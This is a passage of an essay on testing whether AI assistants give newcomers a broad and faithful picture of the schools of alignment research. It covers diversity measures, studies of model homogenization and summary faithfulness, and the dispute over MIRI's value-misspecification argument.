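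The two studies can be reconciled by looking at what their prompts asked for. The follow-up question asked for a different physicist, so any new name counted as a different answer. The prompts for maths problems didn't specify what should vary, and the model mostly changed surface details. A newcomer who asks "What other approaches are there?" could get either kind of variation. An assistant might reply with debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalization. These are four real lines of research, but *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts them all under one heading, scalable oversight. The newcomer would learn four new names, but not that some researchers expect the whole programme to fail.

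Testers should therefore count each school once, even if the assistant gives it several labels. They could also try a request that specifies what should differ, such as "Which researchers think these approaches will fail, and what do they work on instead?" The difference between the two studies suggests that this wording would work better, though neither study tested it.

### Measuring how evenly the mentions fall

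Coverage gives a school the same credit for appearing in one answer as for appearing in all of them. Suppose that 100 answers to an ordinary question contain 200 mentions of schools, divided like this (the numbers are invented):

| School | Answers that name it | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | 100 | 50% |
| Interpretability | 60 | 30% |
| MIRI-style view | 20 | 10% |
| Debate | 10 | 5% |
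| Control | 10 | 5% |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 0% |
| Shard theory | 0 | 0% |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 0 | 0% |

Five of the eight schools appear in at least one answer, so coverage across all the answers is 62.5%. But an average answer names only two, which is 25%. Both figures are correct, and the choice between them can make the assistant look better or worse. The 25% figure is closer to what a newcomer experiences.

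Ecologists have a measure for this kind of unevenness, because a forest with a hundred species is not very varied if nearly every tree is an oak. Hill-Shannon diversity is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to school i. For the table, the terms −pᵢ ln pᵢ are 0.347, 0.361, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150. The three schools with no mentions add nothing. The sum is about 1.24, and e raised to that power is about 3.4. The assistant's mentions are as varied as if it named 3.4 schools equally often and no others. If it named all eight equally often, D would be 8. If 92% of its mentions went to prosaic alignment and 2% to each of the other four, coverage over all the answers would still be 62.5%, but D would fall to 1.5.

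The formula doesn't account for how much the schools differ. If the tester's list separates five varieties of interpretability, an assistant that spreads its mentions over them scores as well as one that spreads its mentions over five rival schools. The highest score is also not necessarily the best. An assistant that scored 8 would mention brain-like AGI safety, which has a handful of full-time researchers, as often as prosaic alignment, which has hundreds. That would be useful to some newcomers but would mislead anyone who took it for a description of the field.

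### Models compared with web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied Hill-Shannon diversity to claims instead of names, and on a far larger scale. They gave 27 models, released between November 2022 and August 2025, 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics. Another model broke the responses into 70 million claims, and software then grouped claims that imply each other, so that paraphrases didn't count as new claims. They then calculated the effective number of different claims for each model and topic.

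Larger samples tend to contain more rare claims, so comparing samples of different sizes would be unfair. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how complete each sample was from the number of claims that appeared only once or twice, and generally trimmed the samples to the same completeness. Someone counting schools can use a rough version of this method. If several schools each appear exactly once in fifty answers, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet.

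Diversity rose over the three years in most model families, with Qwen the exception. GPT-5 reached an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times the figure for GPT-4o, so results from older models may understate the diversity of today's assistants. Still, every model was less diverse than a simple web search. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110 effective claims, almost 19% more than GPT-5, and Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger because their sample of web pages was less complete than their samples from the models.

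This counts against the optimistic view, but less than it might seem to, because the comparison covered far more text than one newcomer would read. It set forty web pages, averaging about 12,800 tokens each, against 200 separate responses from each model. The pages alone come to about half a million tokens, the length of several novels. The comparison is therefore evidence of what a large group of people would come across between them if they all searched or all used the same model. It doesn't show whether one newcomer with an hour to spend would hear of more schools from an assistant or from the three or four search results they had time to open.

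Giving the models passages from the top 20 search results raised their diversity by about 70%. The gain was largest on topics where the search results were varied, with a correlation of 0.73 across twelve countries and a group of general topics. For alignment, an assistant with web search will probably name more schools than it would without it, unless the pages it finds all come from one part of the field. The count is worth running both with and without search.

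Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. The data from Kirsten and colleagues show a similar pattern at the extremes. Under ordinary prompts, the small Qwen 2.5 gave the most valid names, about 4 across ten answers, and Gemini 3 gave the fewest, 1.9. With the forbidden list, Gemini 3 averaged 88 valid names in 100 rounds and Qwen 2.5 only 26. Gemini 3 could produce far more names than it gave by default, while Qwen 2.5 soon ran out. For breadth, a newcomer who is willing to ask follow-up questions is therefore better off with the larger model.

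One of the 155 topics was artificial intelligence, and most of the rest were historical events and public figures. The researchers left out any topic without a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which excludes subjects like alignment's smaller schools. The rise in diversity found for topics like the Berlin Wall or plastic waste may not extend to a theory that a few dozen people discuss on two forums.

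### From physicists to schools of alignment

The general pattern probably holds for alignment too, though the percentages almost certainly differ. Ordinary questions would bring out the best-known answers, asking again in the same words would add little, and asking for something different would add a lot.

Any current assistant will answer "What are the main approaches to AI alignment?" with a list, whereas "Write a short article about a well-known physicist" calls for only one person. With only eight schools to find, one long answer could include them all. Default coverage for alignment should therefore be well above the 2% to 24% that the models reached on the Wikipedia lists. Any narrowness would show up in which schools assistants repeatedly include or omit.

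The prompts also asked for *well-known* people, so Einstein was a good reply. Asking for the "main approaches" similarly favors prominent ones, so an assistant that leaves out shard theory may just be answering the question as asked. This is a reason to include at least one question that doesn't ask for prominent approaches, like "Why do alignment researchers disagree?"

Omissions matter more in alignment, however, because its schools contradict one another. A newcomer who hears only of prosaic alignment may think the other schools share its assumptions. A student who reads an essay on Einstein and never hears of Lise Meitner has missed something, but her work doesn't make the essay wrong, and the many proofs that there are infinitely many primes all reach the same conclusion. The disagreements in alignment may also lead an explanation of one school to mention its rivals, whereas a biography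 of Einstein need not mention other physicists. For example, it is difficult to explain the MIRI-style view without mentioning the methods it expects to fail.

The ten models were also not the products that newcomers now use. Five of them have eight billion parameters or fewer, and even the best are several months behind the current assistants. The researchers queried the models directly, apparently without web search. A consumer assistant adds search results, its developer's hidden instructions and sometimes stored information about the user, and any of these could change which schools it names.

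### How the reference list can decide the result

Between them, the ten models named 121 composers and 77 women philosophers. Their coverage was still lower for composers (2%) than for women philosophers (24%), because Wikipedia lists 4,983 composers and 316 women philosophers. Coverage of proofs also depends on the length of the reference list. Wikipedia gives 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, so a model that produced three of them would cover 25% of that list but 1.5% of the 200 in the wider literature.

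A single answer about alignment can also get several defensible scores, depending on the list and how the tester counts. Suppose an assistant names training on human feedback, constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles), debate, interpretability and control. On the list of eight schools, the first two both count as prosaic alignment, so the answer covers four schools, or 50%. Arb Research's review lists about 70 agendas, so the answer covers 7% if each name counts as one entry. But the review divides interpretability into 14 entries, and a tester who credits the assistant with all of them gets 18 of 70, or 26%.

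Even the most careful lists depend on many small decisions. On the review's *Methodology* page, the reviewers explain that they count something as an agenda if its members share methods or aims, or because of "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". They split and merged many agendas, moved those with no public output that year to the bottom, and made the taxonomy specific to 2025. They also organised the field less around charismatic people and more around types of solution than they had the year before. This structure suits a reader who wants to know what people are working on, but it is less well suited to a test of rival schools, because a school is partly a set of beliefs about what makes alignment hard, and people with opposite beliefs can use the same technique.

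A list can also leave out a research agenda by oversight. A researcher commented on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that his agenda, "Social-instinct AGI", had been on the previous year's list but was missing from the new one. The reviewers added it back. Until then, an assistant scored against the list would have received no credit for mentioning this work.

It is better to combine lists by people who see the field differently than to have an assistant write the list. An assistant that has no information about a school would leave it off the list and then would not be penalized for failing to mention it, which makes the test circular. The 2025 reviewers tried something similar when they asked an AI to rebuild their taxonomy from the papers they had collected, and *Methodology* reports that "the results weren't very good". The same page links to almost twenty other overviews.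 A tester could include any school that appears in at least two of them, and any that its rivals regularly argue against. The second condition protects the MIRI-style view, which a list of current technical work could easily omit.

Finally, the tester has to decide whether every school should count equally. The staff estimates in the first section show how much this matters, if we take 500 people for iterative alignment and the midpoints for reverse engineering, sparse coding and brain-like AGI safety. An assistant that named only iterative alignment would cover 25% of these four agendas but 69% of the people working on them. One that left out only brain-like AGI safety would cover 75% of the agendas and more than 99% of the people. Counting people is reasonable for testing whether newcomers get an accurate picture of where the jobs are, but a test of whether they hear of rival ideas should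 count each school once, however few people work on it.

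## Checking whether all newcomers meet the same few schools

Newcomers as a group can hear of fewer schools even as each person's list grows longer, so the average number of schools per answer shows only how many one newcomer hears of.

### One newcomer and a hundred

This example has 100 newcomers and the eight schools used for the count above, and all its numbers are invented. Without assistants, each newcomer meets two schools chosen at random, while with assistants, every newcomer meets the same five.

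| | Without assistants | With assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that each newcomer meets | 2 | 5 |
| Schools that at least one newcomer meets | 8 | 5 |
| Newcomers who meet a given school | about 25 for every school | 100 for five schools, 0 for three |
| Schools that four newcomers know between them | about 5.5 | 5 |

Each newcomer who uses an assistant learns of more schools, but assistant users as a group learn of fewer. The last row shows that just four newcomers without assistants who compare notes know slightly more schools than any number of assistant users, who have all learned of the same ones.

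The first row matters most to someone deciding what to read next. The third row matters more to the field, because a small school needs recruits. Suppose one in 25 people who hear of brain-like AGI safety goes on to work on it. The old routes would then bring it one new researcher for every hundred newcomers, while assistants would bring it none if it is one of the three schools they leave out.

The effect also depends on how many people use assistants. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for the diversity of a group in which a share x of people use the same AI:

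D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁ + x² D₁

D₀ is the average difference between two people who don't use an assistant, D₁ the difference between two who do, and D₀₁ the difference between one of each. Here, the difference is the chance that two newcomers picked at random, each naming one school they know, name different schools. That chance is 7/8 for two people without assistants and for a mixed pair, but 4/5 for two assistant users. The formula simplifies to 0.875 − 0.075x², where x is the share of newcomers who use assistants. If half of them do, about 12 people still meet each of the three schools the assistants leave out. A quarter of the loss has occurred by then, and most of it comes as use becomes nearly universal.

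### Whether different assistants give different answers

If each assistant named a different five schools, people using different products would cover the whole list between them. The best-known evidence against such variety comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, chose 100, and gathered 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report on in detail. They then compared embeddings of the answers, with scores near 1 for answers that mean almost the same thing.

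One model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues picked out the 50 most similar answers to each question. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if the models' answers were completely distinct.

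But any two sensible answers to the same question will be somewhat alike, and *Artificial Hivemind* has no baseline for that similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) estimated one in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using the original answers of 43 models. Pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The same-question pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

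Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 models, most of them newer, for a metaphor about time 50 times. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare, and much of this variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. This is mildly good news for newcomers, because an assistant that lists approaches to alignment also offers several, which leaves room for a less common one.

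Neither study shows that models are more alike than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and human guides to alignment may repeat one another too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that models had written most of them.

Using several assistants may not help much. According to *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), spreading users across providers does not restore the variety that a group loses. Nguyen and colleagues got more varied work in most of their settings when they replaced a single model with a mixture of five, but they also gave the mixture a range of personas, which could account for the gain. Recent models may range more widely. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that reasoning models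 explored a wider range of research ideas than models without a reasoning step, which produced a narrow set of similar ideas.

For alignment, a tester should directly compare the lists of schools that the answers name, because embeddings could easily miss an omitted school. Two long answers that differ only in whether they include shard theory or agent foundations would have almost identical embeddings. A simple measure of overlap is the number of schools that both answers name divided by the number that either names. If two assistants each name five schools and share four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. If answers from different assistants overlap about as much as answers from the same one, switching assistants adds little beyond asking the same one again.

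### What people do with the same suggestions

Newcomers who start from the same list may still end up with different ideas. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to write very short stories and to suggest explanations for strange events, such as stars vanishing one by one. They collected 50 pieces of writing for each task and each way of working with the AI. Diversity fell most in the condition that stood for people copying the AI's text unchanged. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more varied than when people worked alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied.

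Similarly, a hundred newcomers could get the same five names and follow up different ones, which can make up for the sameness of the list. But this won't lead them to a school that the list omits. The writers could add ideas of their own, while a newcomer is unlikely to reinvent shard theory.

### A simulation of researchers who keep asking an AI

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated a research community that repeatedly consults an AI. Each of the 100 simulated researchers has a string of 20 zeros and ones representing their beliefs, tools and practices. A fixed rule scores every string. Each digit's effect on the score depends on five other digits, so a researcher who changes one digit at a time can get stuck on a string that no single change improves, even though far better strings exist.

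In each round, a researcher has a 25% chance of copying the best string among their contacts if it beats their own. Otherwise they change one digit at random and check the score. Some communities also have an AI that can suggest new values for the last four digits. The non-personalized AI suggests the digits of a top-scoring researcher, regardless of who asks. The personalized AI tries all 16 combinations and suggests the one that works best with the asker's other digits. Researchers accept a suggestion only if it raises their score.

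The AI can serve as an "Oracle", which replaces some learning from others, much as a chatbot's summary might replace a talk with a colleague, or as a "Quant", which replaces some of the researcher's own exploration. Researchers ask it either 25% or 75% of the times they could. Chances to learn from others come up in only a quarter of rounds, so Oracle users ask in about 6% or 19% of all rounds, and Quant users in about 19% or 56%.

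With the non-personalized AI, the researchers' strings became alike faster than without AI, and the community settled on a poor solution. When queries were rare, the community with personalized AI avoided this and did best in both versions. When queries were frequent, it also settled early on a poor solution, and a mixed community in which only half the researchers had the AI did best.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the Quant result by noting that each query takes a turn the researcher could have used to explore. Early on, the personalized AI raises scores a lot, but later its suggestions add almost nothing. In the mixed community, AI users make the quick early gains while everyone else keeps searching. The result depends on the problem, though, because frequent queries to the personalized AI became useful when each digit depended on ten others.

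A newcomer's use of an assistant is closest to the Oracle, but real products personalize advice in a much weaker sense. The simulated AI tests its advice against the true score, which no assistant can do for alignment because nobody knows which school is right. An assistant that remembers a user's background might instead steer a neuroscientist toward brain-like AGI safety and a programmer toward interpretability. This would spread newcomers over more schools as a group, but each of them might hear of fewer rival schools. The simulated researchers also learn at once whether a suggestion is good, whereas a newcomer may need years to find out. The simulation is a reason to want some newcomers to keep arriving by other routes, but it doesn't show how many should.

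### Why evidence about scientists carries over only partly

The largest real-world study with a similar result is about working scientists. For *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI methods. The version that *Nature* accepted covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which 310,957 used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

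Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by converting the papers into embeddings and comparing how far equal-sized samples spread out. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22% less likely to cite one another. The range most likely narrowed because AI methods work best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists to the same problems.

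This is again a gain for individuals and a loss for the group, but the cause is different. The scientists already knew their fields and chose problems that suited their tools, whereas a newcomer who asks an assistant what alignment researchers do is still finding out what the problems are. For most of the period studied, "AI" meant statistical tools such as image classifiers, and the results for the chatbot era are preliminary. The study also leaves out computer science, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

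Evidence from the chatbot era is mixed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the range of topics in physics and mathematics stayed flat after 2022. It narrowed in the health and life sciences, but substantially less once the analysis left out 105 stock phrases. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used AI agents to generate 219,655 research ideas, with no human author to take them in other directions, and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas.

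The mechanism that Hao and colleagues suggest could still affect newcomers later. Experiments on existing models produce plenty of data, and AI tools speed up these experiments more than they speed up arguments about systems that don't exist yet. A newcomer who has heard of all eight schools might choose prosaic alignment for those reasons, and a longer list from the assistant wouldn't prevent that.

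### If the old routes were narrow too

The example of the hundred newcomers favored the old routes because it spread people evenly over eight schools. Forums, courses and mentors probably didn't. Suppose that 90 of the 100 newcomers met the MIRI-style view, 90 met prosaic alignment, and the remaining 20 meetings were split about evenly among the other six schools. Each newcomer would still meet two schools, and the group would still meet all eight.

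The Hill-Shannon diversity of those meetings is only about 3.1, while a shared list of five, with everyone meeting all five, scores 5. By this measure, the assistant helps the group as well as each person. But each of the three schools it omits drops from about three newcomers in a hundred to none. A defender of assistants can fairly reply that those schools were already doing poorly at three in a hundred.

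The group also loses nothing if assistants bring in extra people. If the original hundred keep using forums and courses, and three hundred others who would have done nothing ask an assistant, just as many people meet the small schools as before. No school loses recruits, although the people who meet the small schools are a smaller share of all newcomers.

Telling which of these cases is closest to the truth would require two sets of figures that nobody seems to have published. One is the overlap between the lists that the most popular assistants give to people with different backgrounds. The other is which approaches newcomers had heard of before and after assistants became common. Introductory courses could collect the second by asking applicants to list every approach they know and where they heard of it. Application forms from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might provide a baseline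 if they asked something similar, though they would miss people whom the older routes never reached.

A small sample could miss the rarest schools. With several hundred forms from each period, organisers could check whether the lists have become longer, whether they have become more alike, and whether people who used assistants account for the change. If the lists were longer and the small schools no rarer than before, exposure would have widened for individuals and for the group. If the lists were longer but the small schools had vanished from them, individual newcomers would have heard of more schools, but the group as a whole would have heard of fewer.

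## Checking whether a minority position is summarized faithfully

An assistant can name a school but misstate what its members believe. A newcomer who learns a wrong account of shard theory may be worse off than one who has never heard of it, because they will think they have already considered it. So after counting the schools an assistant mentions, a tester also needs to check whether each summary is accurate.

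### Marking a summary against its source

The tester lists the school's central claims from a primary text, along with the reasons its members give and the qualifications they attach. About ten items are usually enough. As with the list of schools, it is best to do this before reading the assistant's answer, because a fluent summary can make whatever it omits seem unimportant. After reading it, the tester gives each item one of four marks. The invented examples below use the debate proposal.

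| Mark | Meaning | Example from a summary of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The item appears with its force intact | "With ideal debaters, honest arguments should beat dishonest ones" |
| Dropped | The item is missing | No mention that a dishonest debater might build an argument too long to check |
| Weakened | The item appears, but in a vaguer or milder form | "Hearing both sides may help the judge" |
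| Replaced | A different claim has taken its place | "The two systems argue until they agree on the right answer" |

A summary does the most harm when it replaces one of the position's points with something else, because the newcomer has no reason to look further. If the summary leaves a point out, an attentive reader may notice the gap and ask about it.

Dropped qualifications are easy to miss because the claim sounds stronger and clearer without them. Irving and colleagues conjecture only that truth has the advantage in the limit, between ideal debaters, so an assistant that tells a newcomer "truth wins debates" overstates their claim. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) cites Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) as evidence that models summarizing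 scientific papers overgeneralize and add inferences their sources don't support. Scientific papers usually describe a sample and a method, which show how far the result applies. Alignment writers often put the limits of a claim in a subordinate clause or a footnote, so I expect assistants to drop them at least as often.

No assistant can fit ten items into two sentences, so the tester should ask for a summary of the same length for every school, say 150 words, and compare the results across schools. If an assistant keeps eight of ten items for prosaic alignment and four of ten for the MIRI-style view, it is probably summarizing the minority position worse, though that list may simply be harder to compress. It also helps to word the request in several ways. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that ten models changed their stance with the wording of the question, at least on political topics.

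A model can do a first pass at marking summaries for faithfulness, but a person should check its marks against the text. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments about 100 controversial topics and found that the models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misclassified concessions, in which a writer grants the other side a point before disagreeing. Alignment researchers make concessions constantly, and the best-known dispute over MIRI's argument depends on one.

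### The ideological Turing test

A tester from outside a school may misread the primary text in the same way the assistant did. A member of the school can catch that mistake, so the second half of the check is to ask a member whether the summary could pass as their own.

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan (2011), a libertarian economist, adapted it to political views in a blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*. The economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not vice versa. Caplan doubted this but thought that explaining opponents' views was a good test of understanding. He proposed joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question everyone for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would face libertarian readers in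 the same way, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. To pass, a person had to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". Caplan added that the test works less well for highly idiosyncratic views.

Alignment researchers know the idea too, and the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page treats passing as a sign of deep understanding.

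An online bibliography's AI-generated abstract of Caplan's *The ideological turing test* makes the kind of error the test is meant to catch. It opens with the claim that liberals understand conservative thought more accurately than conservatives understand liberal thought. That was Krugman's claim, and Caplan spent much of the post disputing it. The abstract is fluent and includes some of Caplan's own arguments, such as that a position is more likely to be correct if people who learn to explain it end up agreeing with it. Someone who checked only the topics would pass it. The bibliography doesn't give the model or the date, so this is weak evidence about today's assistants. But assistants could easily make the same mistake with alignment posts, some of which open with the view they go on to criticize.

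An early attempt at the test shows why the judges shouldn't know who wrote each text. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried to write as a liberal and reported in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. His readers knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. He also thought he had used too little aggressive rhetoric. An assistant would have both problems. Judges who know a machine wrote a summary may look harder for faults, and they may recognize the assistant by its measured tone even when every claim is right.

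One way around this is to ask a few members of the school to write their own 150-word summaries, give all the texts the same formatting, and pair each with the assistant's summary. Other members then choose the text they would rather sign. They should judge the content and not guess the author, since most people can spot an assistant's prose without knowing anything about alignment. If the two summaries are equally good, eight or more of ten judges would choose the member's only about 5% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence that the assistant's is worse. But ten judges may be hard to find for a school as small as brain-like AGI safety.

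Language models would be easy to test this way, but there seem to be few published results. Even if a model did well, the marking would still be needed, because members may approve a summary that makes their view sound more certain than their own papers do.

### Minority opinions in summaries of many voices

Some questions, such as "Do alignment researchers think current methods will work?", require an assistant to summarize the views of people who disagree. The largest measurements of how such summaries represent minority views come from studies of public opinion.

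*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of Americans' written opinions on ten public questions and their ratings of summaries. In one part, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated a model's summary of other people's opinions, including how well it represented their own. The researchers trained a small language model on these ratings to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an opinion, then used it to score summaries by 18 models.

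To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who answered yes as the minority. All 18 models represented these people less well than the other respondents. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

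The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. One person, for example, liked tariffs because they would restart conversations about race. Most models represented these opinions less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. In randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

These gaps are small, though not trivial by the study's standards. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by somewhere between 0.05 and 0.1 on this measure, and the largest disadvantage for the minority view on tariffs was about the same size. A gap of 0.02 is much smaller, and a reader would probably not notice it.

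The automated judge is a bigger concern. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is much better than the best general-purpose model's roughly 0.20 but still leaves a lot of room for error. People who saw themselves as a minority often wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the judge may give such vague opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because on average those groups contain the same mix of clear and vague opinions as everyone else.

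Alignment's minorities also differ from both groups, which overlapped by less than 10%. Most people who felt alone held fairly common opinions, and most people with unusual opinions didn't know they were unusual. MIRI's researchers know that few people agree with them, and have explained at great length why they disagree. Those explanations give an assistant far more to work with than a survey answer, but also more to leave out. If a newcomer asks what most researchers think, the assistant should give a rare view less space. I think the study is decent evidence that summaries of a whole field tend to represent minorities poorly, but the gaps could be much larger or smaller for alignment.

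A summary can mention a minority's opinion and still leave out the reasons for it. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, looked for this in debates from the European Parliament. They used a language model to work out which arguments supported or attacked each provision of a proposal, and which supported or attacked one another. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which rises with support and falls with opposition. Two arguments on the same side with strengths a and b combine to a + b − ab, and the provision's final strength is

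0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined opposition).

Suppose a provision has two supporting and two opposing arguments, each with a strength of 0.2. Each side combines to 0.36, so the provision's strength stays at 0.5. If a summary leaves out both opposing arguments, the provision's strength rises to 0.68. Every sentence in the summary may be accurate, but readers will think Parliament was in favor.

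Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in summaries of two debates by Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku. One provision, which called for continuing a programme to improve regulation, had a strength of 0.47 in the original debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary contained six arguments against the provision and five for it, while Haiku's contained one against and three for. A standard measure of similarity in meaning scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84, so it barely distinguished them.

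The study is a proof of concept, and its numbers are rough. Haiku also sorted the arguments, and it agreed with human coders on only 68% of a test set. Some of the sentences it counted as support for the regulation programme don't mention regulation. One headline measure, the share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5, counts a provision as a failure if it starts at exactly 0.5 and moves even slightly. Still, the pattern is worth looking for in alignment. A newcomer who asks how researchers plan to supervise very capable systems could get an accurate description of each method that omits most of the MIRI-style objections.

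One proposed remedy is to decide what a summary should contain before a model writes it. Aghaebe and colleagues tried this on film reviews in January 2026. About 40% of the films in their data had critics who contradicted one another on at least one aspect. In their method, a model reads each review and records the critic's opinion of up to seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. The method then uses a formula to search for the overall description that disagrees least with all the critics together. Finally, a model puts that description into words and condenses it.

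With this method, small Llama models represented disagreement nearly as well as GPT-5, as judged by another model. When the small models had to combine the reviews while writing, they did much worse and often left out minority opinions. GPT-5 and the larger Qwen model did well without the extra step, so someone using a current assistant may gain little from it.

The formula can also omit a minority view, depending on how it combines disagreements. Suppose four critics like a plot and one hates it. If the formula minimizes the total distance from the critics' verdicts, it chooses "good", which disagrees with one critic, over "bad", which disagrees with four, and the fifth critic's view is lost. If it minimizes the largest disagreement with any single critic, the two verdicts tie. Aghaebe and colleagues average tied verdicts, which would give "mixed" and suggest that the critics were evenly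 split. A reader would learn more from "four critics liked the plot and one hated it".

For rival schools, I would keep the first step and skip the merging. Film critics can all judge the same plot, but alignment schools disagree about which questions matter, and an average of the MIRI-style view and prosaic alignment is a position that nobody holds. Someone who records each school's claims and reasons separately, one source at a time, can compare them without inventing a compromise.

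All of these studies gave the models the original texts. A newcomer's assistant often answers from memory or from search results, which may include a lot of writing by the school's critics.

### Did MIRI assume that AI would be bad at language?

MIRI's critics and defenders have argued about this question since language models became good at following ordinary instructions. It is a useful test case because a plausible wrong answer is easy to find online.

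The dispute goes back to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which Yudkowsky imagined an "Outcome Pump", a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the user's criteria for judging outcomes.

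GPT-4 would not have suggested blowing up the building. Some people concluded that MIRI had expected AI to lack common sense and had been wrong.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that this misunderstands the story. The device in it isn't an AI, and he had always expected a superintelligence to know what people want. His point was about how much information about human values has to get into a system's preferences, not its knowledge. He guessed that this might be a few tens of thousands of bits, each answering one yes-or-no question. A language model that correctly predicts what you would want for your mother has the knowledge, but in his view that doesn't show it would be easy to make a superintelligence want the same thing.

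Matthew Barnett made a subtler criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He agrees that MIRI never expected AI to be unable to understand human values, and that it always saw making an AI care about them as a further difficulty. But he thinks MIRI also expected it to be hard to obtain a function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. His evidence includes a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cared about. Barnett argues that GPT-4 is close to solving this problem, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a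 sensible answer.

Both sides can cite MIRI's writing from before GPT-4. In a technical agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI warned that a system smart enough to work out its intended goals must still somehow be built to pursue them. This is Yudkowsky's distinction. But Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Rob Bensinger, also at MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect language ability as good as GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI.

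Much of the remaining dispute depends on how good the function has to be. If it only needs to match an ordinary person's judgment, GPT-4 is strong evidence that the problem is easier than MIRI suggested. If it has to stay safe while a superintelligence searches for the outcome that scores highest, a model that answers ordinary questions sensibly may still be far from good enough. Barnett considered this reply and thought the higher standard was unreasonable and didn't match MIRI's earlier essays. I think he is right that MIRI presented specifying values as a serious difficulty in itself. But this doesn't refute the claim that it is hard to make a superintelligence care about human values, and Barnett says he isn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about them.

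Now suppose that an assistant gives a newcomer this invented summary:

"MIRI argued that alignment is hard because human values are too complex for an AI to understand. A system asked to rescue someone from a fire might throw her out of a window. Modern language models understand such requests well, so many researchers now consider this concern outdated, though MIRI remains pessimistic."

It is clear, mentions a real argument and sounds balanced. Marking it against MIRI's side of the dispute gives a different impression.

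| Item | Mark | What the newcomer gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Human values are complex | Kept | |
| The complexity matters for what a system wants | Replaced | It matters for what a system can understand |
| A superintelligence would know what people want | Dropped | No way to see why good answers from a chatbot don't settle the question |
| Making a superintelligence care is the hard part | Weakened | "MIRI remains pessimistic", with no reason given |
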